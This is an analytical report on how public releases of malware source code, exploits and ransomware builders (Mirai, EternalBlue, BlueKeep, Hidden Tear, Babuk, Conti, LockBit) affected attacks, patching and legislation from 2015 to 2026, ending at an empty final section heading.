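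The November peak had a different cause. On November 26, devices carrying Mirai's mark began scanning for a flaw in the service that internet providers use to manage customers' routers remotely. A blogger had described the flaw in an Irish provider's modem on November 7. The flaw exposed a new group of devices, mostly in Europe, and the attack caused an outage at the German provider Deutsche Telekom. The company could update its customers' routers itself and soon did, and the number of infections fell again.

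The source code helped here because someone other than the original authors could add the new method of entry and keep the rest. With only the blogger's description, that person would also have had to write the scanning, control and attack code, or adapt BASHLITE. The release probably saved them weeks of work, though a capable programmer could have managed without it.

Three providers also accounted for about 70,000 of the roughly 233,000 infected devices that dropped out during the later decline. Between September and February, the number of infected devices on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5 percent, and two other providers, in Vietnam and Latin America, cut theirs by 80 to 90 percent.

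### New operators and the attack on Dyn

The release had a clearer effect on who controlled the devices. Twenty-four distinct versions of Mirai reached VirusTotal before the release on September 30. These probably came from the original team, since they improved steadily over eight weeks, with changes such as longer password lists and better concealment. After the release, different operators altered the password list in different ways, and one removed the US Defense Department from the list of networks that Mirai avoided.

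Records from a large American internet provider show how often infected devices looked up each cluster's control servers. The original cluster, which had attacked Krebs on Security and the French hosting company OVH, dominated in late September and early October. Two other clusters overtook it in mid-October.

One of these attacked Dyn on October 21. Dyn ran part of the system that translates website names into internet addresses, and the attack left many people unable to reach Amazon, Netflix, Twitter and other large sites. Of the roughly 107,000 addresses that attacked Dyn, 71 percent also appeared in the telescope as Mirai scanners. The share was 96 percent for the attack on Krebs, so machines not infected with Mirai may have taken part in the Dyn attack.

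The attacker may not have meant to cause such a wide outage. The commands Akamai recorded targeted servers that Dyn ran for Sony's PlayStation network, and the same botnet attacked other gaming services that day. In December 2020, a person who was a minor in 2016 pleaded guilty in the United States to taking part in the PlayStation attack.

Antonakakis and colleagues could not prove that each cluster had a separate owner. Still, the attack on Dyn is the best evidence that the release caused serious harm. The cluster responsible drew more lookups at its peak than the original ever had, and its samples showed no sign of further development, so its operator probably used the published code largely unchanged. A beginner could have rented an attack from Jha's group instead, but only at the group's price and for as long as it stayed in business. The people behind the Dyn attack had their own botnet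 within three weeks of the release.

Skill at changing the code seems to have mattered less. One cluster added new passwords rapidly throughout its life but ranked only 19th of the 33 by lookups. The Zeus leak mainly helped programmers who could build products such as Citadel, but Mirai's release also helped people who only had to set it up, because infected devices recruited more devices without further work.

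### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Programmers have kept building on Mirai for ten years. Hackread's *Mirai Malware Evolves into Hundreds of Variants Driving Botnet Growth* reports a count of 116 branches among more than 21,000 samples. It also reports that one variant, Satori, took over more than 260,000 routers through a flaw in a D-Link model.

The largest recent descendant is Aisuru, which emerged in the second half of 2024. Krebs on Security (2025) describes it as built on the Mirai code. *The Most Powerful Ever?*, an analysis by the Chinese security laboratory XLab, reports that in April 2025 a rival leaked a screenshot that appeared to show about 300,000 active devices. Later that year Cloudflare (2025), which sells websites protection from such attacks, estimated that Aisuru had between 1 million and 4 million.

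In October 2025 the operators of the Aisuru botnet used it to start Kimwolf, a variant for Android devices. Kimwolf infected more than 2 million devices, mostly cheap television boxes from little-known brands, according to The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026). Earlier botnets had to find devices that were directly reachable from the internet. Kimwolf's operators used residential proxy networks, which route customers' traffic through devices in ordinary homes, to reach other devices in those homes that the router would normally have protected.

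The attacks grew enormously:

| Date | Botnet | Largest reported attack, terabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Original Mirai, against Krebs on Security | 0.6 |
| September 2016 | Original Mirai, against OVH | Over 1 |
| 2025 | Aisuru | 11.5 |
| 2025 | Aisuru | 29.7 |
| November 2025 | Aisuru and Kimwolf | 31.4 |

Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* notes that the figure for OVH comes from OVH itself. Cloudflare gives two dates for the 29.7-terabit attack, the third quarter of 2025 in its quarterly report and October 31 in *Aisuru botnet*. The record attack in November lasted 35 seconds and was about 50 times as large as the attack on Krebs.

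Little of this growth can be due to the 2016 code, because it was free to everyone throughout. The later botnets had several times as many devices, some of them on much faster home connections, and their operators had found new ways to break into devices. People able to run Aisuru could have written their own attack code, so by 2025 the release was probably saving its most capable users very little work. It may matter more to the operators of small botnets, about whom researchers publish much less.

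### Police action in 2026

On March 19, 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets: Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. They seized domains and servers that controlled more than 3 million infected devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). The department alleged that Aisuru's controllers had issued more than 200,000 attack commands, and that the operators sold access to other criminals. Its announcement doesn't mention Mirai, but The Hacker News describes all four botnets as Mirai variants.

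In May Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man whom American prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf (Help Net Security, *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation*, 2026). He had earlier told Krebs that someone was impersonating him. In July the FBI and Google took down NetNut, a proxy network linked to devices infected with Mirai variants (Poireault, *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*, 2026).

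It is hard to tell how much the March police operation achieved. Cloudflare blocked 130 attacks of more than 1 terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026 and 805 in the second, which began less than two weeks after the operation, according to its report on the first half of 2026. The number fell to 251 in the third quarter, and Cloudflare (2026) said the police action may have been the reason. But the operation cut off the control servers at once, so a three-month delay would be odd. The second-quarter jump may have come partly from other methods, since attackers were then also bouncing much more traffic off badly configured servers. However, the security company Netscout tied much of the growth in very large attacks in the first half of 2026 to the operators of Aisuru, Kimwolf and JackSkid and to their successors, according to Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline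 before links reach capacity* (2026).

ITPro's *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (2026) reports that Link11, a German company that sells DDoS protection, counted 42 percent fewer attacks on European organisations in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, though the largest attack was 85 percent bigger. Link11 gave the police much of the credit for the drop.

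Mirai traffic persists. Cloudflare classified 57 petabytes of the traffic it blocked in August 2026 as Mirai, about 21 percent of all the network-level attack traffic it blocked from July to September. Cloudflare gives the share as 46.5 percent of the quarter, but that figure does not fit its own totals and may be the share for August alone.

### Why the devices stayed vulnerable

Unlike most Windows computers, many cameras and routers never receive patches. In 2016 few had automatic updates, and some had passwords built into their software that the owner could not change. Manufacturers stop supporting old models that people keep using for years. Antonakakis and colleagues pointed out that owners are also hard to warn, because a camera has no screen to display a message and its maker often doesn't know who bought it.

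Owners also have little reason to act, because an infected camera still works and the attacks harm someone else's website. Internet providers are better placed to help, as Telefónica Colombia and Deutsche Telekom showed, but some have much less incentive than others to spend money on it.

Mirai suited these conditions because its method of entry is largely separate from the parts that control devices and launch attacks. A programmer can swap in a new flaw and keep everything else, much as Metasploit users combine a new exploit with an old payload. Aisuru spread mainly through flaws that were already public, according to XLab. Each newly published flaw in a neglected router let the old code run on another set of devices.

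Kimwolf shows the difficulty this creates for people who publish flaws. On January 2, 2026, the security company Synthient revealed how Kimwolf was spreading, which slowed it somewhat, according to Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026). Several new botnets using essentially the same method then appeared. Their operators may have learned it from the disclosure, but they could also have reverse-engineered Kimwolf or heard about the method from other criminals.

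### What defenders gained from the code

The source code helped Antonakakis and colleagues describe how Mirai worked and design the measurements for their 2017 study. They identified new samples by searching for text strings from the release. The release also included the original password list, from which they could work out which manufacturers' devices Mirai was meant to infect.

Researchers could have done much of this without the source code. One had published a technical description of Mirai by August 31, 2016, a month before the release. Akamai's program for recording attack orders was running by September 27, because engineers had already worked out the control protocol from compiled copies. Anyone who examined the traffic could see the probes' telltale mark. The release therefore mainly saved time and added certainty for researchers who were already studying Mirai. The owners of the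 cameras, who needed help most, could not use the source code.

### Laws on default passwords

Several governments later restricted factory passwords, and Mirai influenced some of them more than others.

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, whose rules took effect on April 29, 2024, bans universal default passwords on consumer devices and requires makers to state how long they will supply security updates. When the government announced that the rules had come into force, it cited the 2016 Mirai attacks as an example of the danger of insecure devices.

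California acted earlier, with a law passed in 2018 and in force since January 2020. It requires any connected device that people can log in to from outside the home network to have a unique password or make the user set a new one before first use. This is close to a direct response to Mirai, but the bill began in early 2017 largely as a privacy measure, partly because of internet-connected toys that recorded children, so Mirai probably affected its final form more than its origin.

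US Senator Mark Warner wrote to federal agencies about insecure devices within days of the Dyn attack, and in August 2017 he and other senators introduced a bill on the subject. It became law in December 2020 as the IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act, which covers only devices that federal agencies buy or use. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 goes much further and will require secure default settings and security updates for most connected products from December 2027. It addresses a much wider set of problems, and Mirai was at most one of many influences on it.

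Lawmakers reacted to the attacks, and the largest ones before the release would probably have drawn some attention anyway. But the attack on Dyn, which used the published code, alarmed American politicians most. To that extent the release contributed to the laws, through the damage its users did. Butler had used Firesheep to embarrass companies into fixing a weakness. Jha had no such aim, and Dyn's customers suffered the harm that alarmed the politicians.

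The password rules also came too late for devices already in use, and they do little against botnets like Aisuru that enter through software flaws. Attackers still exploit weak passwords, however. In November 2026 the Russian company StormWall described Kairos, a new botnet that infects devices whose administrator account has no password, according to CNews' *Эксперты StormWall обнаружили в России первые DDoS-атаки с участием ботнета Kairos* (2026). StormWall put the largest Kairos attacks at more than 2.1 terabits per second and did not link the botnet to Mirai's code.

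## EternalBlue, BlueKeep and the race to patch, 2017–2026

Mirai spread among devices that seldom received patches, but Microsoft had fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue a month before the exploit became public. Attackers still used the exploit in two of the costliest outbreaks on record, both in 2017 and within eleven weeks of its publication. Two years later, Metasploit's contributors published an exploit for BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that looked about as dangerous, but no worm followed.

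### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue attacked the service that Windows computers use to share files over a network. It let anyone who could reach that service run code on the machine without a password and without anyone opening a file. The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed the exploit and kept the flaw from Microsoft for years. On January 7, 2017, the Shadow Brokers announced an auction of dozens of NSA tools, including DoublePulsar, a program that EternalBlue installed to keep access to a machine. The NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. Microsoft then cancelled its monthly patches for February, which it had never done before, and released a patch for the flaw on March 14.

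The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on April 14 as part of a large set, according to CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017). Microsoft announced the same day, in *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017), that patches already existed for most of the exploits. Some of those patches were old. The EmeraldThread exploit, for example, relied on a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in September 2010, according to the dates in Wccftech's *The NSA Effect*. Stuxnet had used the same printing flaw.

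Within weeks, attackers had installed DoublePulsar on more than 200,000 computers, and some criminals were using EternalBlue to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, started on May 12 and infected more than 300,000 computers in a few days. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, stopped most copies by registering a web address that the worm checked before running. Estimates of the losses range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

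NotPetya followed on June 27. The attackers, whom several governments identified as Russian military intelligence, hid it in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used. It looked like ransomware, but its victims had no way to recover their files. There is no reliable count of infected machines. The shipping company Maersk alone had to reinstall about 45,000 computers, and the White House estimated total losses at about $10 billion.

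### How much the published exploit contributed

WannaCry allows an unusually good comparison of malware with and without a leaked exploit, because a nearly identical version existed before the leak. Symantec found that the same attackers had used that version against a small number of organisations between February and April 2017. It spread with stolen passwords, so it could move quickly within a company but not easily between companies. After the attackers added EternalBlue, it spread to hundreds of thousands of machines. The published exploit therefore accounts for nearly all of the outbreak's scale.

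Poor patching was just as necessary to the damage, since the exploit failed on any computer with the March update. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, and their owners had had two months to install the update. Dividing the blame by percentages makes no sense, because removing either cause would have prevented most of the damage.

Without the leak, somebody could have worked out the flaw by comparing Windows files from before and after the March patch, but that is slow work for a flaw of this kind. With BlueKeep, many skilled people had a patch to study, and a working exploit still took almost four months to become freely available. The leak probably saved WannaCry's makers weeks or months, at a time when many owners were still installing the update.

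The published exploit contributed less to NotPetya, which also used code derived from Mimikatz to spread even to fully patched computers. An unpatched machine could give NotPetya a foothold, but the poisoned accounting update had already put it inside its victims' networks. Without EternalBlue, it would probably still have caused very large losses in Ukraine, though losses at some of the multinational companies it reached might have been smaller.

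Defenders gained little from the publication itself. The NSA's private warning had already led to the patch, and owners could install it without seeing the exploit. Security companies did learn what the NSA's tools looked like, which helped them find machines infected with DoublePulsar.

### BlueKeep in 2019

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre discovered BlueKeep and reported it privately to Microsoft. The flaw was in Remote Desktop, a feature that lets people control a Windows computer remotely, and exploiting it also required no password. Microsoft released a patch on May 14, 2019, even for Windows XP, which it no longer supported, and warned that a worm could use the flaw as WannaCry had used EternalBlue. The NSA issued a warning in June. Scans in late May found nearly a million vulnerable machines exposed to the internet, and about 800,000 remained in July.

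Several researchers wrote exploits and kept them private. Immunity, the company Aitel had founded, began selling an exploit to customers of its Canvas tool in July. The Metasploit project published its module on September 6, but by default the module only checked whether a computer was vulnerable. To attack the computer, the user had to enter details of the target by hand, and a wrong entry crashed it. People evidently tried the module, because Microsoft's reports of Remote Desktop crashes rose from about 10 a day to about 100 a day, starting on the day of the release.

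Decoy machines run by the British researcher Kevin Beaumont began crashing on October 23. Hutchins found that attackers were using code from the Metasploit module to install cryptocurrency-mining software. They were working through lists of addresses, and the infected machines did not attack others.

| | EternalBlue, 2017 | BlueKeep, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | March 14 | May 14 |
| Free public exploit | April 14 (31 days after the patch) | September 6 (115 days) |
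| First widely noticed attack | May 12 (59 days) | October 23 (162 days) |

Owners had almost four times as long to patch before the BlueKeep exploit appeared as they'd had before EternalBlue's release, and WannaCry had shown them the danger of not patching. But hundreds of thousands of machines remained exposed, enough for a worm to spread, so the extra time cannot fully explain why BlueKeep did not cause a similar outbreak.

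Reliability probably mattered more. The NSA had refined EternalBlue over years of use, while the public BlueKeep exploit depended on the target's memory layout and often crashed the machine. A worm that crashes most of its targets spreads slowly and attracts attention.

A worm inside a company could also reach fewer machines through BlueKeep than through EternalBlue. Almost every Windows computer in an office shared files, but Remote Desktop was off by default, and BlueKeep affected only versions older than Windows 8. Many administrators had also turned on a setting that made users prove their identity before connecting, which blocked attackers without a valid login.

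The attackers' motives are harder to assess. People who mine cryptocurrency on hacked computers earn money only while the computers keep running and their owners notice nothing, so a noisy worm would have worked against them. The groups behind WannaCry and NotPetya wanted something else, and they may have had no use for BlueKeep in 2019. Two cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

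### What happens when exploit code appears early

Studies of many flaws avoid some of these difficulties. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that researchers announced to everyone at once with flaws they first reported through limited channels. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach a larger share of potential targets, but it did not change the total number of attacks. The effect was strongest when researchers were reporting many flaws, which suggests that attackers take advantage of times when security staff are overloaded.

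An earlier study by the same pair, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), used security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. Security software often recognises an attack only after somebody has written a rule for it, and public details make the rule easier to write, so some of the attacks that seemed to come earlier may only have been detected earlier.

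Most flaws never get a public exploit. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) followed 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploits for 3,164, or about 4 percent. The median time to publication for these was 2 days, but the mean was 91 because a few exploits appeared very late. The BlueKeep module was unusually slow at 115 days, but the typical published exploit appears before most companies have had time to install a patch.

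The most direct test of whether releasing exploit code early helps attackers or defenders is Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6* (2020). Kenna sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first, and the research firm Cyentia analysed its data. They found signs of attacks on 473 of the more than 18,000 flaws added to the public catalogue in 2019. For each flaw, they drew two curves starting when the patch was released. One showed how quickly hundreds of organisations repaired their vulnerable machines, and the other showed how quickly attacks spread among the organisations that eventually detected one.

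On average, organisations repaired half of their vulnerable machines within a month and 80 percent within five months. Attacks took about two and a half months to reach half of the organisations that would ever see them, and six months to reach 80 percent. Comparing the curves, Cyentia judged that attackers had the advantage for 9 of about 15 months. When exploit code appeared before the patch, attacks began an average of 47 days earlier and attackers had the advantage for 12 of the 15 months. Patching did not speed up in response and even slowed somewhat. This is evidence against the idea behind Firesheep that seeing a working exploit prompts faster fixes, at least for system owners. Kenna's follow-up, *Prioritization to Prediction v7*, reported that defenders had the advantage most of the time when the patch came first.

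The number of months is less meaningful than it sounds, because one curve counts repaired machines and the other counts organisations that detected an attempt. The point where the curves cross therefore does not mark when attackers began to win. The sensors also recorded attempts against organisations that did not own the affected software. For three-quarters of the flaws, fewer than 1 in 11,000 organisations detected an attempt.

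The 47-day gap is better evidence, although Kenna Security offered more than one explanation for it. Early code could help attackers directly, or it could help security companies write detection rules sooner and so reveal attacks that were already happening. Flaws with early code may also be the ones that attackers wanted most anyway. Kenna had no dates for the detection rules, so it could not separate these effects. Still, because the finding agrees with Mitra and Ransbotham's, it is reasonable to believe that at least part of the acceleration is real. Kenna's modest advice to researchers was to leave more time between the patch and the exploit.

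### Time from disclosure to attack, 2018–2026

Attackers appear to be getting faster, though by less than the best-known numbers suggest. Google's threat researchers put the average time to exploit a flaw at 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that attacks began, on average, before the patch existed. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) called such early attacks routine.

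An average of this kind combines zero-days, which attackers use before the software's maker has a fix, with flaws that come under attack only after publication. If investigators find more zero-days, the average falls even when attackers take as long as before to use published flaws. Google's researchers counted 97 zero-days among the 138 exploited flaws they tracked for 2023, when the average was five days.

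VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lets us look at the groups separately. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on software flaws, recorded 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025 and 495 in the first half of 2026. The percentages below come from its counts.

| First known attack, relative to the flaw's publication | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day | 29.0% | 23.4% |
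| 1 to 31 days after | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 days to a year after | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| More than a year after | 36.2% | 29.9% |

The median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. The share of flaws attacked within a month of publication rose only from 38.0 to 38.6 percent. Much of the drop in the median came from attackers exploiting fewer old flaws. Within the first month, attacks shifted away from zero-days and toward exploitation after publication. The zero-day share shows no steady trend, since VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) put it at 23.6 percent for 2024.

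The dates of first attacks are also unreliable. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of attacks, using the public database run by Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, where they work. For 2,401 of them, the date of the earliest known attack was only the day a catalogue listed the flaw. In their first attempt, one data feed had also recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack, which affected 40 percent of the dates. After they corrected this and similar problems, only 59 flaws had clear evidence of an attack before the first recorded patch, with a median gap of 7.6 days.

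This matters for reports that measure the time until a flaw appears on CISA's list of exploited flaws. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* reports that the median fell from 8.5 days to 5 and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. Faster attacks could explain the drop, but so could CISA adding flaws to its list more quickly. Rapid7, which owns Metasploit and sells security products, named AI among the causes but did not separate its effect from the others.

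### Whether AI has shortened the time

Nobody has yet shown that AI has sped up exploitation. Most of the fall in Google's average time to exploit came before AI could have contributed much, since it had already fallen to five days in 2023. As late as spring 2025, no model could solve the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking exercises. AI could have sped up simpler tasks before then, such as adapting a public exploit, but none of these datasets records whether attackers used AI.

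Counts of public exploits have become a less useful guide to risk. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws published in 2025, 16.5 percent more than the same-year count for 2024. It attributed much of the growth to AI-generated code, some of which didn't work. Broken exploits are of little use to attackers, but defenders still spend time checking them.

AI is also finding flaws for defenders. Attackers had used only 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck identified as found with AI tools. These figures don't measure how quickly attackers could use AI to exploit flaws that other people find.

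Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied a larger change that began in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, through Project Glasswing. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese firms that could not use the model. The number of their flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds compared with 26 other large firms, roughly in step with disclosures. The number that attackers exploited within three months did not change detectably, staying at about 6.5 a month for the whole group.

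More published exploits therefore did not bring proportionally more attacks, at least over three months. Attackers may have limited time and choose the few flaws they gain most from. But attacks are so rare that Mosk could rule out a doubling, though not a much smaller increase. Only five of the firms' flaws disclosed after the launch were first attacked within 90 days of disclosure, too few to tell whether attackers were moving faster. Attackers also did not have the model. If Mitra and Ransbotham were right that attackers gain most when defenders are busy, the rising number of disclosures could still become a problem once attackers have similar tools.

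## Ransomware source code and builders, 2015–2026

WannaCry combined a stolen exploit with ransomware. Ransomware code has also become public on its own, first as teaching material and later through leaks from criminal gangs. Criminals used each of the main releases, but the evidence that they carried out more attacks as a result is much weaker.

### Hidden Tear and its weakness

In August 2015 Utku Sen, a Turkish programmer, posted the source code of a working ransomware program named Hidden Tear on GitHub, saying it was for education. The published version encrypted only the files in a folder named "test" on the desktop, and anyone who wanted to collect victims' decryption keys had to set up a server. One of the first criminal versions removed the folder restriction with a small edit.

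About three months later Sen said that he had also meant the program as a trap for script kiddies. Ransomware needs a key that nobody else can guess, but Hidden Tear generated its password with an ordinary random-number function that started from the time since the computer was switched on. The same starting value always gave the same password. An encrypted file's timestamp narrowed down that value, so someone helping a victim could regenerate the password. "All my malware codes are backdoored on purpose," Sen said, according to SecurityWeek's *Encryption Flaw Used to Crack Cryptear Ransomware*. His word is the only evidence that the flaw was deliberate. Using such a function is a common beginner's mistake, and he explained the flaw after criminals had begun to use the code.

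The weakness helped early victims, whether or not it was deliberate. Researchers at the security company Bitdefender broke all three versions of Linux.Encoder, which attacked web servers. In January 2016, Sen worked out how to recover files from Cryptear.B, whose author demanded about $500 in Brazilian currency. The author had never arranged for the key to reach him, so paying would have been useless. *Hidden tear and its spin offs*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes 24 more samples. Several stored the key nowhere or sent it to a placeholder address, so Sen's flaw was the only way for their victims to get their files back. Kaspersky saw few of these samples in real attacks.

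Yonathan Klijnsma, a security researcher, objected that Sen, by explaining the weakness, had told criminals what to repair. Some did repair it, and Trend Micro's *Ransomware Recap* describes a later variant with much stronger encryption. Another programmer, Zaitsev, tried to avoid this problem in 2016 with CryptoTrooper, a ransomware program for Linux. He published the encryption part only as a compiled file, so that beginners could not fix the flaw he had left in it. He still met criticism and withdrew the project, but copies remained online.

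Sen's second program, EDA2, had sound encryption, but he put a backdoor in its control panel so that he could copy the keys from any criminal who used it. In January 2016 someone built ransomware named Magic from EDA2 and ran its server on a free hosting service. After a complaint, the host closed the account and deleted the keys, which made the backdoor useless. Softpedia reported that Sen removed EDA2 and apologised.

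A person claiming to be Magic's developer then offered to release the keys if Sen paid three bitcoins, about $1,100, and withdrew Hidden Tear. Lawrence Abrams, who ran the help forum where victims had gathered, persuaded the developer to drop the payment. Sen refused at first but gave in after threats against his employer, and the victims recovered their files, according to Business Insider's *A security researcher created a dangerous virus for fun*. The developer's motive is still unclear. He said he wanted free ransomware off the internet, while Sen suspected he was removing a competitor.

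People kept using Hidden Tear's code after it was withdrawn. *Dual-Use Research In Ransomware Attacks* reports that almost 30 percent of the new ransomware types McAfee discovered in June 2017 used it. That share reflects how easily people could produce new versions, but gives little indication of how many victims each one had.

Genç and Lenzini, of the University of Luxembourg, also took apart 21 encrypting programs from a public malware collection. Nine contained copied code, which they traced to Hidden Tear in six cases and to ordinary programming tutorials in three. One of the tutorials dated from 2005, and one malware author had barely changed a tutorial's sample password. They examined only programs built with .NET, the Microsoft framework that Hidden Tear used, so Hidden Tear's share of all ransomware was probably lower. Code for encrypting files was already easy to find before 2015,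 but Sen supplied a complete program, which saved beginners from assembling one.

Sen later called his experiment a total failure, but *Hidden Tear Ransomware Still Wreaking Havoc* (2017) reports that he thought he had partly succeeded in making victims' files easier to recover and had briefly hurt people who sold ransomware. It is hard to check whether he hurt the sellers, but any damage did not last.

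### Babuk and the attacks on virtual machines

Babuk was a criminal gang that appeared in early 2021, and its code became public twice that year. In June somebody uploaded its builder to VirusTotal. The Record could not establish whether the leak came from a failed sale, a rival or a researcher. In September an alleged member who said he had cancer posted the full source code on a Russian-language forum, according to Tech News Day's *Babuk Ransomware Full Source Code Leaked on Hacker Forum* (2021). The archive held versions for Windows, network storage devices and ESXi. ESXi is VMware software that runs many virtual computers on one physical machine, so an attacker who encrypts that machine can disable all of them at once.

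An outsider soon used Babuk against Windows machines, asking for $10,000 per victim, in a campaign that Cisco Talos, a security research group, named Tortilla. The ESXi code took longer to spread. SentinelLABS's *Hypervisor Ransomware* identifies ten ransomware families that emerged between mid-2022 and mid-2023 and used it. To find them, the researchers compiled a reference copy from the leaked source, searched for programs containing an ungrammatical message that Babuk's author had left in the code, and compared each match with the reference.

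Criminals who knew Windows well but had never written for Linux, on which ESXi programs depend heavily, gained the most. Groups with few resources made few changes to the code. One version from March 2023 attacked only a list of mainly VMware file types, as the original did, so it encrypted just six files when SentinelLABS ran it on an ordinary test folder.

Some better-organised groups may have benefited too. Conti, then one of the largest gangs, had struggled to get its own ESXi program working, according to its internal chats. Its program appeared in April 2022, seven months after the Babuk leak, and an early version closely resembles Babuk. SentinelLABS also found similar code in a program resembling one used by the gang REvil, but REvil had been using its version since June 2021, before the source leaked. The gangs could have hired the same programmer or passed code among themselves,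 so the public leak may not explain some of the ten families. Four other large gangs, including LockBit, seem to have done without the leaked code, since their ESXi programs showed no obvious resemblance to Babuk.

### Conti's code and chats

On February 25, 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Conti ransomware gang announced its support for the Russian government. Two days later an anonymous leaker, apparently Ukrainian, began publishing the gang's internal chats in retaliation. The source code of Conti's Windows ransomware followed in March.

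Reusing Conti's leaked code required programming skill. The hacking group NB65 used a modified version against Russian organisations in spring 2022, and LockBit offered its partners ransomware based on Conti's code in early 2023. LockBit already had good ransomware of its own, so the leak probably gave it little more than a familiar program to attract former Conti members.

The chats were more informative than the code, and showed a business with middle managers and a human resources department. *Money Over Morals* (2023), an academic study of the leaks, concludes that Conti succeeded an earlier gang, Ryuk, and relied on the operators of the Trickbot malware to get into victims' computers. About 18 percent of the aliases in leaked Trickbot records also appeared in Conti's chat system. Conti shut down within three months of the leak and its members moved to other gangs. The war and the difficulty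 of collecting payments from victims worried about sanctions probably also contributed to the shutdown.

### The LockBit 3.0 builder

LockBit supplied ransomware to affiliates, outside criminals who carried out the attacks and kept up to 80 percent of each ransom. In September 2022 a developer associated with the group leaked the builder for the latest version of its ransomware, according to Trend Micro. Two people published slightly different copies, compiled four days apart.

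Using the LockBit builder took much less skill than reusing the Babuk or Conti source code. The user edited a text file of settings, such as which programs to shut down and what the ransom note should say, and the builder produced the encrypting program and a decryptor. The LockBit source code did not leak.

Securelist's *Lockbit leak, research opportunities on tools leaked from TAs* reports Kaspersky's analysis of 396 LockBit 3.0 samples. According to Security Affairs, 312 of them were made with the leaked builders. Many samples used the builder's default settings with few or no changes, which the researchers attributed to haste or laziness. In 77 of the 396, the ransom note did not mention LockBit, which suggests that outsiders made them. The number made by outsiders would be higher if some kept the LockBit name. These figures do not measure the number of attacks, because one attacker can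 produce many files and antivirus companies collect only some of them.

Not all of the first outsiders to use the leaked program were beginners. Soon after the leak, Kaspersky investigated an attack by a previously unknown group calling itself National Hazard Agency. The group explored the victim's network and spread through it using methods similar to those of established gangs. It evidently already knew how to run an intrusion and used the leaked program for the last step. Other users contributed less of their own. In 2025 a group advertised "Babuk Locker 2.0", which Rapid7 (2025) found to be LockBit 3.0 under another name, although Babuk's own code had been public for more than three years.

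### What a criminal needs besides the program

LockBit's terms give a rough idea of what its ransomware was worth. The gang's share, about 20 percent of each ransom, paid for the ransomware, the negotiation site, the site for publishing stolen files and the use of a feared name. An affiliate in good standing who switched to the leaked builder could save at most that share, and would lose the two sites and the name. The builder was worth more to people no gang would accept, but they were the least likely to have the other things an attack requires.

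**Access.** Before encrypting anything valuable, an attacker has to get into the network and gain wide control of it, often with Cobalt Strike. Conti used Trickbot for access. About 90 percent of the samples Kaspersky examined were set to spread through a Microsoft administration tool, which requires administrator rights. A few samples contained logins specific enough to identify the intended victim, so their makers had already broken in or bought the passwords.

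**Negotiation.** National Hazard Agency's ransom note gave a price, an email address and an account on Tox, a private messaging program. LockBit had its own chat site, and researchers obtained conversations with victims when the group's management panel leaked in May 2025. *Inside LockBit* (2025) analyses 51 of them and finds that affiliates followed much the same routine with each victim. New criminals can copy that routine, but victims have less reason to believe that an unknown group will send a working key.

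**Hosting.** Magic's keys disappeared because its developer used a free host. Gangs that publish stolen files also need a site that stays online despite complaints and police attention. Ransomware leaks now include more of this infrastructure. In May 2025 somebody linked to the VanHelsing gang offered the gang's source code for $10,000, and the code that became public included the panel for tracking victims and payments, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Leaked ransomware source code likely to lead to more attacks* (2025). A newcomer could use that panel instead of writing one, but would still have to keep it running.

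Ransomware victims usually pay in cryptocurrency. Anyone can trace these payments on a public ledger, so criminals have to launder the money by breaking the trail before they convert it to ordinary currency. *Inside LockBit* uses those records to follow the gang's payments. Zeus users faced a similar constraint because they needed money mules. Cryptocurrency has eased this constraint, which may be one reason ransomware attracts more newcomers than bank fraud did.

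### Whether the leaks increased attacks

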